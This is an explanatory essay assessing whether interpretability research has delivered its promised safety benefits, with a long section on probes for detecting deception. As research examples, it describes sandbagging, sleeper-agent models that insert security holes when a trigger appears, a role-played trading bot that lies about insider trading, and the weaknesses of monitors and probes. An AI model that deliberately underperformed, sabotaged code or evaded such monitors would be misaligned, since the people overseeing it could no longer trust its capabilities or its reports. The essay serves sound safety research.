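# Have the safety payoffs promised by interpretability research been delivered?

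## What interpretability papers promise for safety

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a model's behaviour by studying the numbers and computations inside it. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, needs this kind of study because programmers don't write its behaviour directly, as they do for an ordinary program. It gets its abilities from training, an automatic procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text and completes tasks well. Engineers choose the procedure and the data, but nobody chooses the computations that result, so an engineer can print out every number and still not know why the model picked one word over another.

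People studied the insides of neural networks long before chatbots existed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces this work back to 1969, when Minsky and Papert analysed which functions particular networks could and could not represent. By 2014 researchers were making pictures of what an image-recognition network had learned, with edges in the early layers and more complex patterns deeper in. Worry about dangerous AI did not drive the 1969 work, but it drives much of what is now called mechanistic interpretability, which looks for the internal mechanisms that produce a behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) distinguishes this approach by its ambition to reverse-engineer whole networks and its "strong motivation towards AI safety".

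Most safety tests look only at behaviour. Testers give the model a task, or try to provoke it into something harmful, and read its output. This works poorly if they doubt that the model's good behaviour is genuine. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compared it to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. If researchers could read a model's internals, they would have a second source of evidence, which the model could less easily distort by behaving well.

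In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) report that many people in the field value interpretability research for its safety benefits, but they want to count better-performing models as a benefit too. Barez and colleagues say it is not clear that current methods can handle the failures that behavioural tests miss.

### The tools, and a model that gets a question wrong

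Suppose a developer is testing how much chemistry a new model has learned. The developer asks for the boiling point of ethanol, and the model deliberately answers 95 °C, though it could have given the correct figure, about 78 °C. Researchers call this sandbagging, and in the transcript it looks the same as an honest error. In December 2025, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind warned that a developer who underrates a model may protect it too weakly.

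The model works through the question in a series of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every piece of text. Researchers hope that if the model is about to write 95 when it could have written 78, the activations will contain some trace of this. The tools differ in how they look for that trace.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts one property from a model's activations. To test for sandbagging, a researcher records activations from many honest answers and many deliberately wrong ones, trains a probe to tell them apart, and runs it on the ethanol answer. Probes take very little compute to run, but the researcher has to know beforehand what to look for and have labelled examples of it.

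A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, learns without those labels. It is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary it has learned. People or other AI models then work out what each feature stands for. For the ethanol answer, the features might include "alcohols", "temperatures" and, if the dictionary contains it, "giving a false answer". The dictionaries are incomplete. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but Amodei thought that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. Failing to find a feature for false answers is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

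Steering changes a model's activations, while a probe only reads them. The researcher adds or removes a direction (a fixed pattern of numbers associated with a concept) and observes the effect on the model's output. If removing the direction for false answers changes the model's answer from an incorrect 95 to the correct 78, the researcher has reason to think the direction helped cause the error. A probe that flagged the answer would not show this on its own. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began to mention the bridge in unrelated conversations.

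An attribution graph maps which features contributed to an output, and by what route. In Amodei's example, a model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature triggers "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" triggers "Austin". A graph of the ethanol answer might show a path from "this is a test" through "give a false answer" to "95". If the graph were accurate, nobody would have to guess at the model's motive.

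### Six kinds of promise

Some interpretability papers describe the use of their findings only by stating that they "could inform safety research", a phrase that Orgad and colleagues place at the vague end of their scale. On 11 March 2022, Neel Nanda, who now runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, posted an early list of possible benefits, *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*. A theory of impact is an account of how research is supposed to lead to a practical benefit. The list contains 19 arguments Nanda had heard for how interpretability research might reduce existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably final.

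Nanda called the contents "pretty scattered and early stage thoughts", stressed that they were his own and not Anthropic's, and admitted that he had not thought hard about the categories. He later said that the post had taken him "1-3 hours" and that some of the theories were much more important than others. He had also asked a small discussion group to rate each item out of ten, but told readers not to take the scores seriously. The list is good evidence of what people in the field were hoping for, but it would be unfair to grade it as a set of forecasts. It drew a long rebuttal in 2023, *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability*, which criticized the idea of auditing for deception, among others.

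The discussion group put *finding the cause of a failure* first. In Nanda's version, researchers look inside a model to see why it gives misaligned answers (answers that serve some aim its developers did not intend), which speeds up all other safety research. Google DeepMind made this promise more specific in 2025 with the example of a model that has slipped a security hole into the code of a monitoring system. Investigators would need to know whether the model was scheming or confused, because the two call for very different responses, and a company that wants to warn others will need evidence that withstands scrutiny. The team thinks interpretability has its best chance here because investigators need to explain only one incident, not the whole model.

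*Detecting deception* came second. Nanda saw it as a fallback in case interpretability proved harder than he hoped. Researchers might catch a deceptive model by inspecting random parts of it and recognising what they found, without having to understand the whole model.

*Auditing a finished model* is the more demanding version. It came third, and the group disagreed about it more than about any other item that scored well. The developer trains the system, checks it for misalignment, and releases it only if the check gives enough confidence. Nanda compared this to a mulligan, a free second shot in golf. If the model can recognise that it is being tested, testers learn little about how it would act elsewhere. Google DeepMind's team suggests using steering to suppress that recognition and then running the test again.

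*Guiding training* covers several of Nanda's items. Human raters could reward a model for doing the right thing for the right reasons. Researchers could inspect a model early in training, before it could hide anything. Most ambitiously, they could build an interpretability tool into the loss function, the score that training tries to reduce, to penalize the model whenever the tool detected deception.

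Nanda and his group disagreed about whether interpretability tools were more promising for training models or for auditing them. Nanda doubted that a tool would keep working if models were trained against it, because the training might produce a model that deceives in a way the tool cannot detect. He had more faith in audits, because a model gets no feedback on how its thoughts look from the inside and so has no obvious way to learn to disguise them. Others in the group had more faith in using the tools during training. They thought that a capable deceiver might not find it so hard to hide from an audit, but that the first deceivers to emerge in training would be clumsy, so a tool could help steer the process away before any skilled ones appeared. In 2025, Google DeepMind's team was excited about using interpretability in training but conceded that enough training pressure breaks every such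 method, and that anyone proposing one has to beat the plain alternative of better training data.

*Monitoring a deployed model* while people use it is missing from Nanda's 2022 list, whose items concern models before release or what regulators and rival companies might do. Google DeepMind's newer list includes it. A probe reuses numbers the model already computes, so it adds almost no computation to each answer. A company could therefore run one on all its traffic and pass only the suspicious cases to slower, more expensive checks. This is a more modest aim than reading a model's goals, but a company can tell fairly soon whether it works.

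*Supporting a formal safety argument* is not on Nanda's list. Such an argument is a set of explicit claims, each with its evidence, that together explain why a model's risk is acceptable. Two of his items come close. One is that companies might come to regard looking inside a model as part of due diligence before release, and the other is that regulators could write better rules if tools existed to check compliance. The group had little enthusiasm for the second and ranked it 18th of 19. Documents of this kind now exist, such as Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which argues from eight numbered claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It is unclear how much interpretability can contribute to such an argument. Google DeepMind's team has given up on proving a system aligned because it considers interpretability good for producing insights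 but weak on completeness and precision.

| Promise | Item on Nanda's list | Group's rank, of 19 | Where the test comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the cause of a failure | 1 | 1 | Tracing the causes of misbehaviour after it is seen |
| Detecting deception | 4 | 2 | Detecting deception with probes |
| Auditing a finished model | 3 | 3 | Finding a hidden goal planted in a model; Measuring whether Claude knew it was being tested |
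| Guiding training | 7, 9, 18 | 8, 13, 6 | Using a model's internals to guide its training |
| Monitoring a deployed model | none | none | Screening for misuse in deployed chatbots |
| Supporting a formal safety argument | nearest: 10, 11 | 12, 18 | Interpretability as evidence in Anthropic's risk reports |

Sparse autoencoders could serve several of these purposes, so they have no row of their own, and the comparison between them and simpler methods is relevant to more than one promise. Some of Nanda's other items are very hard to check, such as the hope that researchers across machine learning would care more about understanding their models.

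### A promise with a date

None of Nanda's 19 items has a deadline, but a goal in Amodei's April 2025 essay does. He wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

In the same essay, he made a separate and larger bet that within five to ten years interpretability will become an "MRI for AI", a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced systems. That means some time between 2030 and 2035, so nothing that happens in 2027 can settle the bet. The 2027 goal is smaller, and it is a company's target for its own work, which is weaker than a prediction that the work will succeed.

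Amodei did not define the words in the goal. He gave no error rate for "reliably" and no list of problems against which to measure "most". The best guide to "model problems" is his description of the eventual brain scan, which should have a high probability of finding tendencies to lie or deceive, power-seeking, weaknesses to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), and the model's cognitive strengths and weaknesses. "By 2027" could mean by the start or the end of that year. Even so, a tool would not meet the goal if it found only what ordinary testing had already found, or if it missed most of the flaws that researchers had planted in a model as a test.

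Amodei's essay also expected developers to use the scan alongside training, much as doctors use one scan to find a disease and another to see whether the treatment is working. He thought such tests would likely become a key part of how Anthropic decides whether to deploy its most capable models. Outsiders can look for signs of this use. He acknowledged that it did not exist yet, writing that there was "still a gap from abstract theory to practical value". As evidence that the gap was closing, he cited one exercise in which a team at Anthropic planted a flaw in a model and other teams looked for it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

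Amodei had reasons to be optimistic in public, because he was recruiting for Anthropic's interpretability team, urging competitors to spend more on interpretability, and planning to sell it to industries that need to explain their decisions. But he also warned in the essay that the work might come too late, because he thought AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. He has since become more worried. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities, partly because AI that helps to build its successors could outpace "our ability to understand and control these systems".

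For most of its history, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to fully understand how neural networks work. On 3 December, with the deadline between a few weeks and a year away, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now puts more of its effort into research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

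## How to tell a delivered payoff from a hoped-for one

A team that wants its research to affect safety work within 18 months needs a way to tell whether it has. In May 2026, Orgad and colleagues set a stricter standard than publication or a general feeling that a finding is useful. They call interpretability work actionable if it produces insights that guide people's decisions towards an aim outside interpretability, and if people would not have made those decisions otherwise.

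That rules out many cases. Suppose a probe flags the ethanol answer of 95 °C as deliberately wrong. If the interpretability team uses the flag only to train a better probe, the flag has had no effect outside interpretability research. If the developer strengthens the model's safeguards but had already decided to do so because of its biology scores, the probe made no difference. The probe counts as a delivered payoff only if the developer would otherwise have taken the low chemistry score at face value. Software that blocks dangerous messages automatically can still qualify, because someone had to decide to install it.

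Orgad and colleagues' definition also counts better performance, so a safety payoff has to meet that definition and improve safety too. Their examples include new chess concepts that researchers extracted from the program AlphaZero and that grandmasters could learn from. Another is Mamba, a language-model design influenced by interpretability findings about how models learn from examples in a prompt. People outside the field could use both results, but neither made an AI system safer. Some safety researchers count better performance as a drawback of interpretability research.

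### Concreteness and validation

Orgad and colleagues rate interpretability work on two scales. Concreteness is how precisely someone has described the action the work is meant to support, and validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps outside interpretability.

Orgad and colleagues give a 2021 study by Geva and colleagues as an example of work that is low on both scales. It proposed that some layers of a language model act as a memory, retrieving stored information when certain patterns appear in the text, but it recommended no particular action. In 2022 Meng and colleagues used this idea to edit what a model had stored by changing a few of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) without retraining it. Their method is high on both scales because they specified the edit exactly and tested its effects. Some proposals fall in between because they are concrete but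 untested, such as methods for checking what a scientific model has learned so that scientists can decide whether to trust its predictions. Orgad and colleagues give no example of work that is vague but well tested, and it is hard to think of one, because an action has to be specified before it can be tested.

Other people's work moved the memory idea from one corner of this scheme to the opposite one in about a year. So a low position is not a criticism, and some researchers defend interpretability as basic science regardless of its present uses. Orgad and colleagues agree that exploratory work drives the field, but they acknowledge that the successes they list are a small fraction of the literature.

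They blame several barriers for this. Conferences accept papers on new methods that have no application, while reviewers may dismiss an application as "merely engineering". Interpretability researchers have no agreed benchmark of success, whereas a new method elsewhere in machine learning has to score better on an established one. Many of them study how small models predict a single word, though users read whole answers. People outside the field often lack the expertise to use the tools. Most methods also need direct access to a model's weights, which the companies with the most powerful models usually keep private. As a result, few people outside those companies can try the tools on the models that worry safety researchers most.

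### Five tests

Validation, as Orgad and colleagues define it, covers several things, and a method can achieve some without the others. A probe might detect every lie that researchers planted and still do no better than a person reading the transcripts. This section therefore splits the two scales and the requirement of a changed decision into five tests.

| Test | How a probe for sandbagging could pass |
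|---|---|
| Is the use named concretely? | Its developers state that a flagged chemistry answer triggers a second round of testing |
| Does it work where the answer is known? | It catches models that researchers trained to give false chemistry answers |
| Does it beat simpler methods? | It catches more of them than a second AI model that reads the transcripts |
| Was it used on a production model? | A company runs it on a model that it sells or is about to release |
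| Did it change a decision? | The company adds safeguards that it would otherwise have left out |

A *concrete use* matters because nobody can check a vague one. If a paper promises only to inform safety research, nothing that happens later could show that the promise was broken. Orgad and colleagues want researchers to name who will act on a finding, what they will do, and where. A reader could then check years later whether it happened.

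*Known answers* matter because, on a real model, nobody may know whether 95 °C was a lie, or therefore whether a probe that flags it is right. Researchers get round this by planting the flaw themselves. In 2024, Casper and colleagues ran a competition in which people used interpretability tools to look for backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, in image-recognition networks. Participants reached a detection rate of 49%, well above what an older family of methods allowed. Because the organisers had planted the backdoors, they could also count the ones participants missed, which is the number a safety team most needs. But a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by itself.

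The comparison interpretability researchers most often omit is with simpler methods. Orgad and colleagues accuse the field of "grading on a curve" by comparing interpretability methods only with each other. They want comparisons with ordinary tools such as better prompts or further training, which often did better at steering on one benchmark, AxBench. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey, treats fair comparisons on real-world tasks that the researchers have not hand-picked as the highest standard, and describes such evaluations as "relatively uncommon". A tool that only ties with a simpler method may still be useful if the two miss different cases, but researchers have to show that they do.

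*Production models* differ from most of the models in research papers. They are much larger, they write long answers, and their makers have trained them heavily to behave well. A method that works on a small model may fail on them or cost too much to run. A separate test is also useful for a practical reason: a tool that a company uses in its own release process has at least proved workable within deadlines and computing budgets, and acceptable to colleagues who don't work on interpretability.

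A *changed decision* is closest to what Orgad and colleagues mean by an action. It's also the hardest to establish, because nobody can observe what the company would have done without the tool.

A tool can pass a later test and fail an earlier one, so changing a decision, the final test, doesn't prove that it passed the others. A company can run a probe on a production model because its staff already have one, before anybody has compared it with a simpler method. If the company delays a release because of a false alarm, the tool has changed a decision by giving a wrong result. Conversely, a university group may have a probe that beats every baseline but that nobody uses.

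In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Philip Quirke (2026) found a similar problem in the evidence that researchers use to assign a job to one part of a model. He studied attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. When he disabled a small set of heads in one model, Qwen, it got worse at arithmetic with clock times. He could also read information about the task from the heads' activations. Restoring the leading head's normal activation while the model processed the prompt repaired 82% of the damage.

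Three kinds of evidence would lead many researchers to conclude that the head helps to select the operation, but a fourth did not support this. Quirke copied the head's activation from a prompt about addition into a prompt about subtraction, to see whether the model would start to add. The log-probability of the addition answer (a measure of how strongly the model favoured it) rose by 1.21. But it rose more, by 1.34, in a control where the two prompts called for the same operation, so the head was carrying general context rather than an instruction to add.

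### What is known about the field as a whole

In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) measured how much interpretability research had influenced natural language processing (NLP). They built a citation network of 185,384 papers, consisting of papers from two leading NLP conferences between 2018 and 2023, the papers these cited, and the papers that cited them. They also surveyed 138 people, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability, and sorted 556 papers by hand based on their titles and abstracts.

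Of the 138 respondents, 133 considered interpretability work important. Most thought NLP would have progressed more slowly without it, but not that progress would have been impossible. People who worked on interpretability, or read a lot of it, rated its effect lower than everyone else did, perhaps because they knew the average paper and outsiders knew only the famous ones. Respondents found it least useful for engineering large language models, for which 31% called it unimportant.

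The evidence from citations is mixed. Mosbach and colleagues looked at papers from outside the field that a citation database had marked as highly influenced by one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers. More than a third proposed new methods, which is good evidence against the complaint that nobody builds on interpretability research. But 28 of the 50 most-cited papers outside the field were not highly influenced by any interpretability work.

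The study is only indirect evidence about safety, because it concerns progress in NLP and covers a broad category, "interpretability and analysis". For instance, some of the new methods reduce bias and cite collections of stereotyped sentences, which a researcher can use without looking inside a model. Orgad and colleagues, who include Mosbach, now describe the influence as mostly conceptual and say that most citations do not credit interpretability with changing how anyone trains, designs or evaluates a model.

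Orgad and colleagues also report that 21.8% of submissions to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, were explicitly flagged as insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer. This figure is hard to interpret. The share in the whole field could well be higher, because these researchers had chosen to submit to a workshop on actionability, but a single dissatisfied reviewer was enough to put a paper in the count. The remaining 78.2% did not necessarily deliver anything either, because a reviewer may be content with a good proposal. When the Workshop on Actionable Interpretability (2026) returned in October, at another conference, its organisers were still inviting ways to measure real-world impact, "particularly in production environments".

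The closest thing to a later count comes from Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper that criticises research on explaining AI models for producing methods faster than standards. They had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from three major conferences in 2023 and 2024. By this count, 76% of the papers "demonstrate or discuss" a concrete downstream impact. The question doesn't separate demonstrating an impact from discussing one, so a paper about a tool in daily use and a paper with a hopeful final paragraph would both get a yes. Only 11% of the papers included a study with users. The percentages are also rough, since the researchers agreed with 88% of the 25 language model answers they checked by hand.

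Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used such methods. Fifteen (44.1%) said that explanations had helped significantly, and the same number said they did not know how to check whether an explanation was any good. Some of the reported help may be real, but users who can't check an explanation can't easily tell whether it helped them. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part.

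None of these studies counts safety promises, and nobody appears to have published such a count. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) used a language model to classify 55,794 conference papers by their titles and abstracts. The model put 2,328 of them under AI safety, and interpretability was the largest topic, with 657. The classification doesn't show how many of those 657 papers promise a safety benefit, or how many of the promised benefits were delivered. A count would be feasible. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers and compared the wording of each with the strength of the method behind it, although those claims were about cause and effect inside models rather than safety benefits.

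Interpretability is not the only field that rarely measures real-world effects. Reiter (2025), in *Examples of evaluating real-world impact*, searched a large archive of NLP papers for those that measured a deployed system's effect on its users. He estimated that perhaps one in a thousand did, and two thirds of those mentioned it only briefly.

### Grading one paper

The five tests are easier to judge on a real example. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) presents ACC++, a method for tracing the set of components that together produce a behaviour, called a circuit, and the signals that pass between them. In the paper's main task, a standard exercise, the model reads that Mary and John went to the store and that John gave the bottle to someone, and it should supply "Mary". On this task, ACC++ cut the average circuit in Gemma-2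 2B, a small open model from Google, from 688 components to 87. In GPT-2 Small, an older and smaller model, it showed that one component receives quite different signals depending on which of the two names comes first.

Franco and colleagues write in their closing "Broader Impacts" statement that tools of this kind support "auditing, debugging, and safety analysis of deployed systems". They add that ACC++ can help practitioners "diagnose prompt-sensitive failure modes" and "detect spurious mechanisms", where a model gets its answer in a way it shouldn't.

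The statement partly meets the criterion of concrete use. Auditing and safety analysis are whole fields of work, but diagnosing failures that depend on a prompt's wording is a recognisable task. The statement leaves out who would do it, on which system, and what they would then decide.

The statement does not pass the known-answer test. Franco and colleagues compared their circuits with ones that earlier researchers had found for the same tasks, and the overlap was high. That is a reasonable check on the method, but it does not test the promised benefit. Nobody planted a spurious mechanism to see whether ACC++ would find it. In the main experiment, Franco and colleagues traced only prompts that the model answered correctly, so they had no failures to diagnose.

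The paper also includes no comparison with simpler methods, only with other interpretability methods. For failures that depend on wording, an obvious simpler method is to reword the prompt fifty times and count the wrong answers. Unlike the count, a circuit might explain *why* one wording fails, but the paper doesn't test whether that explanation helps anyone fix the problem.

Franco and colleagues used GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M, Gemma-2 2B and the multilingual model mGPT, all far smaller than current commercial chatbots. Tracing one prompt in Gemma took about a minute on a data-centre graphics processor, which is fast enough for an auditor with a few hundred suspicious prompts but too slow for a company that wants to check all its traffic. The signals were also less readable in Gemma, by far the largest of the three models compared on this measure. By the researchers' own criterion, 31% of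 its signals had a meaningful description in plain language, compared with 63% in GPT-2 Small. The researchers don't report anyone making a decision because of the method.

One partial pass out of five is a poor result for the promise, but we can learn little from it about the quality of the science. Moshkovitz and colleagues are severe critics, but they exempt research that mainly aims to understand how models work. Franco and colleagues candidly warn that readers should treat the automatic descriptions as "suggestive rather than authoritative", and they recommend checking the descriptions before relying on them where safety is at stake.

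Machine-learning conferences ask authors to write impact statements, and many authors write similar ones. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, predicts in its impact statement that better methods "will advance current approaches to AI safety and robustness". *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), a study of how unstable circuits can be, expresses hope for "a solid foundation for policy and safety decisions". A vague paragraph written at a conference's request is weak evidence of what the authors were trying to do. Promises that people volunteer, in an abstract or a company's research plan, should be held to a higher standard.

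### Who gets the credit

A university paper on open models is fairly easy to judge, because most of what happened is in the paper. Use inside a company is harder to judge, and a lack of published uses is weak evidence that there are none. A company that catches misuse with a probe has good reasons to keep quiet, since a description could help attackers evade the probe and competitors copy it. Often a use may go unreported only because nobody writes it up, as when an engineer looks at some activations, notices a fault in the training data and fixes it. Surveys of the literature would miss almost all of this. Only one of the people who answered Mosbach and colleagues' survey was an industry practitioner who did not do research, and they built their citation network around two academic conferences, although much work on the insides of models appears in company blog posts.

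Companies choose which uses of interpretability to make public. For example, staff decide which investigations to describe in a system card, the report on a model's abilities and safety tests that often accompanies its release. Suppose an interpretability team looks into ten odd behaviours and explains one of them well. The system card may describe that one and leave out the other nine. Readers would then learn that the tool can work, but not how often it does. To find that out, they would need the full list of attempts, preferably one drawn up before anybody knew the results.

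Secrecy makes the field look less useful than it is, while selective reporting makes it look more useful. There is no reason to expect these effects to cancel out, and outsiders cannot measure either one.

Even a well-documented success may have several causes. For example, a tester reading transcripts might notice that a model's chemistry answers are strangely bad. A probe then flags the answers as deliberately bad, and extra training brings out the model's real ability. If the tester's suspicion would have led to the extra training anyway, the probe contributed nothing by Orgad and colleagues' definition. If the company would have ignored the suspicion without the probe's result, the probe deserves a large share of the credit. The people involved may honestly disagree about what the company would have done.

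A dated plan from before the finding would show what the company meant to do. A second team could work on the same problem without access to the model's internals, and its result would show what the tools added. Without either, the best witness is whoever approved the release or ordered the retraining. That person seldom writes the published account, which usually comes from the team that built the tool.

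## Detecting deception with probes

Nanda's discussion group ranked detecting deception second among the promises of interpretability research. Probes take the least compute of the tools researchers have tried for this. *Monitoring concepts*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, describes the hope as monitors that take little compute and flag some hidden misalignment in deployed systems. It estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 people work full time on this and related uses of a model's internal concepts.

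### How a linear probe works

Most deception probes are linear, meaning that they score an activation with a weighted sum. A developer who suspects that a model gave the wrong boiling point for ethanol on purpose could build one in four steps:

1. *Collect labelled activations.* The developer records the activation *h* at one layer for many honest and many deceptive replies. In a large model, *h* is a list of several thousand numbers.
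2. *Fit the weights.* A standard procedure called logistic regression finds a weight for each number in *h*, making up a list *w*, and one extra number *b*, the bias. It chooses them so that *w·h + b* tends to be high for deceptive replies and low for honest ones. (The dot means multiplying each number in *h* by its weight and adding up the results.)
3. *Score new text.* The probe computes *w·h + b* for the ethanol answer. A reply consists of many tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the probe usually averages the score over them.
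4. *Set a threshold.* The probe flags any reply that scores above it.

If activations had only two numbers, the ethanol answer might have *h* = (2, −1). With *w* = (0.5, −1) and *b* = −0.5, its score would be 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, so a probe with a threshold of 1 would flag it.

Researchers then test the probe on replies whose labels they know. *Recall* is the share of deceptive replies that it flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of honest replies that it flags. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both. *AUROC* is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive reply scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so it does not depend on a threshold. A perfect probe gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5. A probe with an AUROC below 0.5 tends to score honest replies as more deceptive than the lies. Some papers instead report *balanced accuracy*, the average of recall and the share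 of honest replies that the probe does not flag. Guessing gets 0.5 on this measure too.

A probe with a good AUROC can still be useless. If it flags a fifth of all replies, there are too many to investigate, so researchers often set the threshold so that it flags only 1% of ordinary, harmless answers. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) describe a probe that had a good AUROC on one set of lies but flagged none of them at such a threshold.

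### Two promising results

In April 2024 a team at Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models that the company had trained to misbehave on a cue. One wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes if it gave 2024. The team built a probe from only two short texts, in which an AI is asked whether it is helpful and answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The difference between the model's activations on the two texts served as *w*. Before the model began its answer, this probe picked out the prompts that would lead to sabotage with an AUROC of 0.993.

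The team was suspicious of such an easy success, so it tried 1,000 random directions. Most did badly, but the best reached 0.953. Whether the model was about to sabotage the code was one of the most prominent differences between activations in the middle layers, so many crude methods could detect it. The team warned that this might be a side effect of how it had trained the sleeper agents, and that a model that became deceptive by itself might look quite different inside.

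Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, moved on to lies that nobody had trained the model to tell. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) studied Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how the probe was trained. Goldowsky-Dill's team fed the model simple factual statements as if the model had written them. Each statement was used twice, once with an instruction to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world and once with an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. Since the statement was the same both times, the probe could not learn to recognise its wording. The team also left out the activations from the last few tokens, where it becomes clear whether a statement is true, because they wanted the probe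 to pick up the model's intention.

They then tested the probe on more realistic lies. In one test, the model plays a trading bot that receives an illegal tip, may trade on it, and then has to report to its boss. In another, it deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. Natarajan and colleagues report an AUROC above 0.96 for the probe in such tests. At a false positive rate of 1%, the reported recall was at least 96%.

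That recall figure appears to have been too high. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They could reproduce the result only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code, which set the threshold using the scores of single tokens instead of averages over whole answers. When they corrected it, recall on a set of role-playing lies fell from 96% to 73.2%, which means the probe misses more than a quarter of them. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that their thresholds were unstable.

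### Different kinds of lie

Natarajan and colleagues used the same recipe on a smaller model, Google's Gemma 2 9B, with ten sets of lies. The average AUROC was 0.689, but it was only 0.518 for sandbagging, the kind of lie in the ethanol example, and 0.374 for one set of lies told under pressure. Probes trained and tested on the same kind of lie scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. Gemma's activations therefore contained the information, but a probe trained on one kind of lie often used the wrong direction to detect another.

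The wording of the two instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation among 2,000 probes. Choosing the best wording for each set of lies raised the average AUROC to 0.797, although Natarajan and colleagues made that choice after seeing the results. They advise companies to decide which kind of deception worries them and train a probe for it. This is sensible for a company with a known problem, but many safety researchers worry most about kinds of deception that nobody has seen yet.

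*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test, with 72,863 lies and honest replies written by four open models. According to Al Zami and colleagues, probes trained on pairs of instructions performed close to chance on most of its seven datasets. In the hardest dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, though it has already shown that it knows. The benchmark's probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12 on that dataset.

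Al Zami and colleagues show that a *good* score on this dataset can be misleading. In 125 of Llama's 139 lies, the model denies knowing the answer, so a rule that only checks for such denials gets an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations. To remove this shortcut, they compared lies with honest denials that had identical wording. Their main probes, built from activations recorded while a model played honest and deceptive characters, then did no better than random directions on two of the four models. Another probe was built by contrasting questions the model could answer with questions nobody could, each followed by the same scripted denial. It distinguished the lies from the honest denials on two models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth.

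A contest in July 2026, Aletheia's Quest, compared probes with a language model that reads the transcript and judges whether it contains a lie. EleutherAI, a research group that took part, reports that the organisers' three probes averaged AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.64 and the judge 0.76. The judge's lead came from the easier of two datasets, and on the harder one it averaged 0.56, about the same as the probes. EleutherAI's researchers raised the judge's average to 0.926 by having it answer the question itself and list the claims in the suspect's reply before giving a verdict. Adding signals from inside the suspect model raised the average to 0.945, but one of those signals was the model's own opinion of its honesty, so only part of this small gain can be credited to probes. All five linear probes that the group examined rated honest replies as more deceptive than lies on at least one unfamiliar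 dataset.

### What counts as a true example

These scores all depend on the labels being correct. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), all at Google DeepMind, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to cause a false belief to achieve some goal.

One difficulty is that deceptive behaviour can be a reflex. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet because whining has got it into the garden before, without any thought about what its owner will believe. A sleeper agent that sabotages code when its prompt contains "2024" may also be acting by reflex. To find out, researchers would have to vary the situation and see whether the behaviour depends on what the model takes other people to believe.

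Role-play is another weakness of deception tests. In a common honesty test, the model plays a Secret Service agent who guards classified documents and has a reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its ramrod-straight posture and calm face, which suggests that it was writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write prompts like those in the test, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The insider-trading test has the same weakness because its instructions give the model a trading bot's name and personality.

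A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model from China, and then found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. If Gemini had come to believe this, it was mistaken rather than lying when it said "I am Qwen".

Mislabelling seems to be common. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples and had another model check the labels against fuller information, which changed about 25% of them. Cooney and colleagues had a model review one of the *Liars' Bench* datasets, and it disagreed with 34% of the labels for lies and 13% of those for honest answers. The reviewing models also make mistakes, so these figures measure disagreement more than error. Still, a probe's recall means little if a third of the examples labelled as lies may be mislabelled.

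Many researchers now try the easier task of detecting statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its motive. They still have to establish what it believes. Cooney and colleagues tried to do this by training 13 versions of Qwen, each with a secret that it discusses in its chain of thought but denies in its answers. One version believes that the user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when it translates the user's words into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

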